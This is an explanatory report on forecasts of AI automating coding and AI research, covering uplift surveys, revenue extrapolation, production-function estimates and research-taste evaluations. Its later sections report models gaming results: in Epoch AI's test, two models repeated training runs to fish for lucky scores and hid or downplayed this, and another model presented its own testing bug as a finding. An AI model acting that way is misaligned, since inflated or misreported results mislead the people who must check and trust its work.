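| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at full automation is 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

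The forecast depends heavily on the estimate of today's uplift because that uplift is close to one. An uplift of 2x is less than twice an uplift of 1.2x, but after subtracting one from each, it is five times as large. Errors in the threshold matter less. Raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, which supports using uplift rather than time horizons.

The alternative values in the table come from four sources. METR's trials suggested 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. A survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, where AI presumably helps less than with coding alone. The 32x figure comes from the full AI Futures Model. The authors lowered it to 20x because the model doesn't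 account for coding tasks that AI can complete, but less efficiently than people.

The doubling time is based on weaker evidence. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling every two months. But the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

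The two surveys come from the same company but aren't very comparable. The first figure is a median among participants chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. In December, Kokotajlo had hoped for a high-quality uplift study every six months for several years, but the group got these two figures instead.

The 1.8x speed-up from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5 in METR's November pilot suggests faster growth, since only four months separated the two models. If Opus gave a 2x uplift on the pilot task, Fable would give 3.6x, and uplift minus one would have doubled in about three months. But the pilot covered only one task, and the 2x is an assumption.

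The full model also includes AI speeding up the growth of effective compute, and it assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 100% at a finite level of ability. Uplift minus one then doubles faster as AI becomes able to do the last tasks. This helps explain why Kokotajlo's final median is six months earlier than the one the simple calculation gives with the same inputs.

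### Extrapolating revenue

The third method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. It relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The best score was rising by about 15 points a year in August, which implies tenfold annual revenue growth, the rate Anthropic had achieved for several years. To allow for an expected slowdown, the method uses a current growth rate of five to seven times a year.

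They then have to guess how much the leading company would be earning just after it achieved an Automated Coder. Revenue is growing so fast that a tenfold error in this guess would move the date by only 14 to 17 months at those growth rates. But the relationship between revenue and ability could easily change. The AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company that kept its best model for its own research might reach full automation without the expected revenue.

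In December the group had described a cruder version that doesn't need a threshold for coding. AI companies' revenue was then about $20 billion a year and growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group also said that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### How the dates have moved

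In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, an AI company develops a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply, which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo later said that his median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, although many readers took March 2027 as the authors' forecast. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

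A scenario needs specific dates, and the most likely date (the mode) can be well before the median. In Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast, the 10% date is ten months before the median of November 2027, while the 90% date is 29 months after it. Since the later probability is spread over a longer period, the most likely month is probably before the median. Lifland's forecast has an even longer tail, with a 90% date 40 years after the median. Someone can therefore think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect the milestone to arrive later.

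| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (related milestones) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasts made in December 2025 gave later dates mostly because of corrections to the model. With Lifland's settings, the version used for *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its replacement predicted one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of the speed-up from AI before full automation. The old model left out diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and including the computing power needed for experiments added another. The last year came from new estimates, mainly of how time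 horizons grow.

The model had given December 2028 when Lifland was saying 2030. Because Lifland had never fully trusted the model's date, correcting a five-year error in the model moved Lifland's own median by only about two years.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought the dates forward again, this time mainly because of new evidence. They switched to METR's larger set of tasks and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, so the continued growth surprised him. He also cut the time horizon he thinks full automation requires from three years to one, a judgement based on how impressive he found one model, Opus 4.6. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward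 by about six months on a plain exponential trend.

The August revision added the uplift and revenue methods. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. Kokotajlo also compared real progress with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. If the milestone was due 21 months after April 2025, it would take 28 months at 75% of the pace and arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo moved the final forecast one month earlier because of this comparison.

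These medians are probably already out of date. In November the group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone that includes coding, would likely arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

### Objections to the forecasts

Much of the evidence on uplift comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, which METR's first trial showed can be badly wrong. Kokotajlo agrees that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but replies that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration was growing. That is a fair defence of the growth rate, but the forecast date also depends on an accurate estimate of today's uplift. The exaggeration may well have grown too, since the first survey came soon after METR published its slowdown result and the second came after coding agents had become far more popular.

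A reader questioned whether meeting any uplift threshold, however high, would show that a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers, and put this to the AI Futures Project. The output without people could still be zero, as it would be with compilers. If AI instantly does all but one-twentieth of the work, the uplift is 20x, but nothing ships if the remaining twentieth is essential and only people can do it.

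The full model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually learns every coding task, since its developers find it unrealistic that people would stay better at some of them forever. That seems reasonable in the long run, but the forecast also depends on how quickly AI learns the last tasks. If those tasks are hard to grade, as Erdil and colleagues argue, uplift could stay near 20x for years while companies still needed engineers.

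The agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it seems. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and they already had rough dates in mind. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output first. Kokotajlo reports guessing the inputs without working out the dates they implied. Even if nobody was biased, all three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so a mistake in it would move all three dates together.

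Kokotajlo and Lifland's disagreement may be a better guide to the uncertainty. They used the same model and the same three methods, but their medians are 26 months apart. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that the two forecasts weren't getting closer as the predicted dates approached. Lifland thought the reader's way of measuring the gap was misleading, but agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning".

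The model also doesn't treat training data as a separate limit, because it assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that including data properly would delay full automation a little, at least where AI-generated data isn't good enough, and this is part of why his own forecast is later than the model's. Anyone who thinks, as Mechanize does, that the main obstacle is a shortage of realistic, well-graded practice should probably move the date back further.

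Halstead also raises the possibility that agents' honesty and judgement will improve more slowly than their technical skill. An agent that hides its failures needs supervision however well it can code, so the uplift trend might slow. Halstead thinks the current trend already reflects some of this. Partly to allow for unknown problems, Halstead cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

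Some omissions suggest that full automation could come earlier. METR originally tested models with basic tools, and a reader argued that better tools would let an AI split long jobs into pieces it could check. One author replied that METR had since tried other tools and was more confident in its results, but agreed it would be reasonable to lower the required horizon a bit. Halstead also notes that the model's projections of spending on computing power date from December 2025 and now look too low.

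### Later dates, and other milestones

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed to *AI 2027* but expected superhuman coding much later. It first estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and then how much longer it would take before such an AI could replace engineers at a real AI company. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives the result as January 2032. After allowing for factors outside the model, FutureSearch moved its median to November 2033. It took this two-step method from the AI Futures Project, so the large gap between its date and Kokotajlo's came from different judgements about the steps. The forecast predates the rapid progress of 2026, and FutureSearch might well choose an earlier date now.

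One outside commenter on the April update first said their view was between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, the commenter put their date for the Automated Coder close to Lifland's, but admitted that their views weren't very stable.

The most distant forecasts are usually for something broader than coding. A 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project discusses, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These two milestones should be fairly close together, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the questions through. At the end of 2025, prediction markets put even odds on artificial general intelligence by 2030, while the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI talked about 2027 or 2028.

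Forecasts about AI research can also conflict less with the coding forecasts than they seem to. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI won't have fully automated AI research by the end of that year. In September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could already fully automate it. Both could be right even if an AI company reached Automated Coder in 2027, because people might still be choosing the experiments.

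## How much does faster coding speed up AI research?

How much an AI company's research gains from faster coding depends on how much of the research is coding. Suppose a researcher suspects that models learn to program better if their training starts with easy examples. The project might go like this:

| Step | In this project | Is it coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Decide that the order of examples is worth investigating | No |
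| Designing an experiment | Choose a model size, the orders to compare and a measure of success | No |
| Writing code | Sort the examples, change the training program and test it | Yes |
| Waiting for compute | Queue for chips, train the models and watch for crashes | No, apart from repairs |
| Reading results | Judge whether a small improvement is real or due to chance | Slightly, for scripts that draw graphs |
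| Deciding what to do next | Repeat the test on a larger model, or drop the idea | No |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, but counts writing code and collecting data as part of designing an experiment. AI can help with the other steps too, but leaving that aside shows what faster coding could achieve alone.

Say the project takes 80 hours of the researcher's time, half of it spent coding. The training runs take another three days, during which the researcher works on something else. If coding became instant, the project would take 40 hours, so the researcher could finish twice as many projects in the same time. That is the most that faster coding can achieve unless other work also gets faster or code can replace some of it. Brooks applied the same arithmetic to programming tools. Making coding eight times faster would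 cut the project to 45 hours and increase output about 1.8x, which is already most of the possible gain. Each project would still need three days of training runs, so doing twice as many projects in the same time would take twice as much computing power.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. It gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. The two baselines probably don't differ much, because code per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and only began to climb in 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

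If coding is half the work of a research project, faster coding can at most double the number of projects researchers finish. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that the average project contains at least four times as much code as before, unless the extra code has nothing to do with research.

Some of that extra code could replace other work. Instead of spending a day working out which of ten ways to order the examples is most promising, the researcher could have an agent write all ten and test them on a small model. An agent could also build a tool that picks out strange results, so the researcher would spend less time reading through results. In that case faster coding could more than double output. But the extra code might also be of little use.

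In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa worked out what the 8x figure implies for researcher uplift. Kwa uses "uplift" to mean serial uplift, so 2x means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast, including thinking and going to meetings. Doubling researchers' speed is worth more than doubling their number, because additional researchers would have to coordinate with one another and couldn't do successive steps at the same time.

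Economists relate inputs to output with a formula called a production function. Kwa begins with the simplest common one, Cobb-Douglas:

*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*).

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. When *β* is one half, output is the square root of the product of *C* and *N*. METR used the same formula for the engineer who divided the day between documents and pull requests.

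If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is

*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83x. This pessimistically assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.22x.

The estimate depends heavily on *β*. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable, and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The same formula gives 1.9x if coding took 30% of researchers' time before AI, and 4.3x if it took 70%. The uplift is above 2x only if coding took more than a third of their time. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time. This would help estimate *β*, although a company that started now would have missed the years before agents.

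### Can more code make up for less of everything else?

Cobb-Douglas assumes that the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is exactly 1. If producing a given amount of code takes 1% less time relative to other work, people who use their time well will produce *σ*% more code relative to other work. Kwa compares inputs with a low elasticity to left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and inputs with a high elasticity to butter and margarine.

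A more general formula, the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) production function, allows *σ* to take other values. The uplift is then

*U* = [*β* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *g* is the coding uplift. Nobody has measured *g* at Anthropic, but it is possible to work backwards from the amount of code, because the model also implies that

*M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1).

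When *σ* is 2, for example, a coding uplift of 4.8x fits the figures. The uplift formula becomes 0.5 × 4.8 + 0.5, which is 2.9. Researchers in this case move from spending 50% of their time on coding to spending 83%, or 1.66 times as much. Since they also code 4.8 times as fast, they write about eight times as much code. Kwa repeated the calculation for other elasticities:

| Elasticity *σ* | Coding uplift needed for 8x the code | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
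|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The coding uplift varies enormously with the elasticity, but the researcher uplift hardly changes because a higher elasticity affects it in two opposite ways. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend more time coding, so some of the extra code comes from extra hours. This means AI sped up each hour of coding by less than it seemed, which lowers the estimate of researcher uplift. But the code also contributes more to the research, which raises the estimate.

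For elasticities near 1, the combined effect is approximately

change in ln *U* ≈ *β*(1 − *β*) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (*σ* − 1).

The part in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, so *M* is e², or about 7.4. The two effects cancel at that point, and Anthropic's 8x is close to it. For any elasticity from 0.5 to 2, the estimate stays within 3% of 2.83x.

This is a coincidence, and it won't last if the amount of code keeps growing. With 20 times as much code, the same range of elasticities would give uplifts of 3.4x to 6.0x. If Anthropic's trend continued, the increase in code was already above 10x by the end of June.

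The table also helps narrow down the elasticity. If it were 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding and would code more than 100 times as fast as before. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5.

This is in some tension with the study by Demirer and colleagues, who estimated an elasticity of about 0.25 between code and the human work that turns it into released software. AI research is different work, so its elasticity may differ. But if the elasticity at Anthropic were also 0.25, producing eight times as much useful code would require a coding uplift of about 270x. Someone who trusts the low elasticity could therefore conclude that much of Anthropic's new code wasn't worth writing. Kwa infers that the code is useful from researchers' choice to write it, so the method works only if they choose well.

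### How much of the extra code counts?

Anthropic calls 8x "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Possible corrections have these effects:

| Correction | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.83x |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33x to 2.66x |
| Researchers spend 70% of their time coding when 50% would be best | 2.2x |
| New code uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1x |
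| Half of the new code is useless | 2.0x |
| Wordier code, and less help with high-stakes code | 1.84x to 2.08x |
| Code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of it is useless | 1.6x |

The two ranges come from Kwa's more detailed model, and the other rows apply the Cobb-Douglas formula.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most. A mistake in a script that draws a graph wastes a few minutes, while a mistake in the code for a large training run can waste weeks of computing power, so people check the training code more carefully. Kwa assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If low-stakes code used to take 70% of coding time, producing eight times as much code overall would mean speed-ups of 13.8x on low-stakes code and 2.4x on high-stakes code, and a researcher uplift of 2.39x. The uplift stays between 2.33x and 2.66x if low-stakes code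 took anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time.

The wordiness of AI-written code could matter more. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI as when they couldn't. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, and dividing by it reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4x. But most of the recent growth probably isn't due to wordiness. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters. Wordiness could explain that growth only if the newer models were far wordier than the older ones, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't. Code might still have become more bloated if researchers stopped reading it. Anthropic could check this by having AI delete every unnecessary line from samples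 of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

Some code works well but does little for research. People at METR have had AI diagram how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. Anthropic describes more useful work from April 2026, when Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic was unlikely to assign someone to those errors for four years, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's usual work.

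The CES formula accounts for some of this, because each additional piece of code adds less than the one before. There is also a limit to how useless such code can be if people choose their tasks sensibly. If AI makes a task 25 times faster and someone chooses it over their core work, an hour spent on it by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core work. Otherwise, the task wouldn't be worth doing even with AI. Kwa suggests using this limit in future models to calculate a more cautious minimum for the uplift.

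Researchers may spend too much time coding, though. Coding with agents can be more fun than the alternatives, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. If researchers spend 70% of their time coding when half would be best, they do only 60% as much other work as before. With eight times as much code, their output is √(8 × 0.6), or about 2.2, times what it was. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one incentive to code too much, but people may still do so because they enjoy it.

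The 8x figure also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products. If researchers' code grew only fourfold while product engineers' code grew much more, the uplift for research would be 2x. Uneven growth within the research teams would also lower the estimate. If half of the researchers merged 15 times as much code and the other half merged the same amount as before, the average increase would still be 8x, but the average uplift would be about 2.4x.

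Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents alone was probably above 2x, with a central estimate of about 2.5x. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that 2x was plausible but thought Kwa relied too much on a single measure. Rush suggested that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless. In that case, there would be about 2.5 times as much real code, and the uplift would be only about 1.6x.

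This is close to an estimate Ryan Greenblatt had already made in April in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He guessed, with low confidence, that the serial uplift was about 1.55x, and thought 4x very unlikely. Anthropic's poll had given about 4x, although the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Rush's objection seems strong. Reasoning about the elasticity can't resolve it, because the corrections multiply, and two modest ones are enough to bring the estimate below 2x. An uplift between 1.5x and 3x fits the evidence from mid-2026. Measuring the amount of code can't narrow that range much until somebody also measures how useful the code is.

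### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a reliable figure for researcher uplift wouldn't be enough to work out how much AI research speeds up, because researchers also need R&D compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments. A researcher who finishes twice as many projects needs twice as many training runs. If the company has no spare chips, the researcher has to delay the runs or use smaller models, which may give less reliable answers.

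Greenblatt's Redwood Research post models this with another Cobb-Douglas function:

research progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that research would go *X* times as fast if researchers worked *X* times as fast and had *X* times as much R&D compute. If only labour speeds up, research speeds up by less. An uplift of 2.83x gives an R&D speed-up of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77x. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x.

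The split between 0.55 and 0.45 is Greenblatt's judgement and doesn't come from fitting the formula to data. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order, and this makes a big difference:

| Exponent on labour | R&D speed-up from 2.83x uplift | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37x | 10.1x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 3.5x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.7x |

If the uplift is as large as Anthropic's raw code figure implies, AI would already have doubled the pace of research with an exponent of 0.7, but would still be far from doing so with an exponent of 0.3.

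Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, give a reason to think that labour matters a lot. They imagine an AI company with as much computing power as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. This is a good argument against a very small exponent, but it doesn't show what the exponent is. Losing researchers could also slow progress more than adding them speeds it up, because a company with too few researchers would leave chips idle, and extra researchers would have to wait for chips.

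The formula also leaves out AI progress from using more computing power for final training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, and AI labour speeds up only the algorithmic part. An uplift of 2.83x would make algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast (⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ ≈ 1.51). Doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3x.

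In April, Anthropic reported that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa points out that this is compatible with a researcher uplift above 2x, and uses 3.5x as the uplift needed for a doubling. But an uplift of 3.5x would double only progress in algorithms. Anthropic was describing overall progress, which would take an uplift of 5.3x to double, so its statement is even easier to reconcile with Kwa's result.

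Other estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling are mostly higher. Greenblatt's understanding is that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and R&D compute matter equally, each has an exponent of one half, so the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or between 4x and 9x.

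Cotra adds an effect that Greenblatt deliberately left out of the formula. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. After several months of faster progress, the uplift needed might be about 10x. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would mean about 40x if its staff's answer of 4x were correct. Greenblatt thinks 40x would do much more than double the pace. Anthropic may have regarded the 4x as a loose impression, in which case the two views could be closer than they appear.

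All these conversions hold R&D compute fixed to isolate AI's contribution, but companies keep buying chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to increase its R&D compute proportionally. If Anthropic responded to an uplift of 2.83x with 2.83 times as much R&D compute, research would go 2.83 times as fast instead of 1.77. Anyone who measured only the total acceleration, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to do for capabilities, would then have to work out how much of it to attribute to AI.

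Greenblatt expects the formula to hold roughly for increases of less than 30x in labour or compute. Beyond that, the elasticity of substitution between the two matters more. Cobb-Douglas sets it at 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates a lower elasticity, about 0.83, at which the pace of research approaches a ceiling if compute stays fixed. If labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling is 32 times the original pace. At an uplift of 2.83x, the two formulas give almost the same R&D speed-up, 1.68x with Cobb-Douglas and 1.64x with the lower elasticity. At an uplift of 100x, they give 10x and 6x.

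## Can AI do the research as well as the coding?

If coding takes up half the time in a research project, even instant coding would only about double the number of projects researchers can finish. For a larger gain, AI would have to take over the rest of the work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results. Researchers call skill at these two tasks "research taste".

The project described earlier tests whether models learn to program better when their training starts with easy examples. It takes taste to decide that this idea deserves three days of training runs when nine other ideas are waiting. If the small test model then improves by half a point, it takes taste to judge whether the improvement is luck and whether it would still appear in a model a hundred times larger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the best researchers' taste is worth roughly four times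 the median researcher's. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treated taste as the one part of AI research that still clearly belonged to people.

### Why taste is hard to grade

Tests can grade a piece of code in seconds, but grading the choice of an experiment usually requires running it. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that take about 5,800 to 20,900 hours per run on an H100, a widely used AI chip. Reinforcement learning could plausibly involve 10,000 attempts at a task, which for OpenRSI's 18,432-hour task would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for eleven weeks. Many experiments take far less computing time, but researchers learn less from them about how a method will work in a large model.

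The results are also noisy. If a researcher trains the same model twice, the scores will differ slightly because each run starts from different random numbers. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, in which each solution had to run 200 times to get a reliable score. That many runs is practical when training is so short, but a large language model takes too much compute to train 200 times to check one idea.

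Researchers have therefore looked for easier ways to mark a judgement right or wrong. In *Proof of Time*, models predict which papers will win awards or collect citations, and the researchers have to wait to check the predictions. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which requires no experts but may favour fashionable work. Anthropic's benchmark TASTE contains pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model scores well if it prefers the same proposals as experienced researchers. Because researchers often disagree, Anthropic concentrated on cases where they agreed. A commenter on the LessWrong summary, *TASTE*, calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can predict what experts like, and the experts may be wrong about what will work.

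### Giving an agent the whole project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents complete research questions and had experts read the results, so they didn't need an answer key. The questions came from two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other required designing a way to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

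The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical fault people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. The reviewers were impressed by much of this, and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

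Both agents settled on an approach too early. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but after five hours it had some basic positive results from the first and dropped the other two. The other agent abandoned its hypotheses one after another because of small, weak experiments, then concluded that no signal of the kind it wanted existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues had seen the same haste in trial runs, so they had barred the agents from writing anything for the first 48 hours unless a second AI judged that they had explored enough, but this didn't solve the problem. Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, despite instructions to use it.

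AI reviewers also read the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. If AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, companies could use them to train research taste into models by reinforcement learning. But the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, and because both final papers were bad, we can't tell whether it recognized their flaws or may reject everything.

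Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, had a more precise target. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after accounting for slower training, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

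Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. A company using these agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

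InnovationEval measures the ability to carry out an idea as well as taste. Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of them matched the original result, so part of the shortfall comes from carrying out an idea rather than thinking of one. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. This was also an error of taste, and much the same one that Kirgis and colleagues' agents made.

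The comparison is also harsh. Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and most human researchers with 3,000 hours of chip time probably wouldn't find anything as good. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, both of which could have made them stricter. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead that study, also argued that software will still need engineers. They acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for their position, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. Before the results were in, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

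Two questions is a small sample, but the failures were consistent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared. The main reason for caution is that every model in the study is now several versions old.

### Smaller pieces of research

More recent models have attempted shorter tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 of these tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. All of this work would have needed revision if an employee had handed it in.

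The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything involving judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The program ran as written, but Astra misinterpreted the result, where a careful researcher would have wondered why so many answers were missing.

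Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, which is a bad sign for plans to have models grade one another's research. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had in October. If the tasks and grading were comparable, that is a large gain for one new version.

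Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. These results fit that description fairly well, since an intern can do skilled work but usually gets the question from someone else and has a supervisor check the answer.

### Signs that taste is improving

Models do much better at judging research when the answer can be checked. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would perform better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote that P-Zero Research was preparing an evaluation of research taste, and that in preliminary results Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on the checkable tasks. Partly because of these results, two AI Futures Project forecasters changed or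 set their estimates of how fast AI's research taste is improving.

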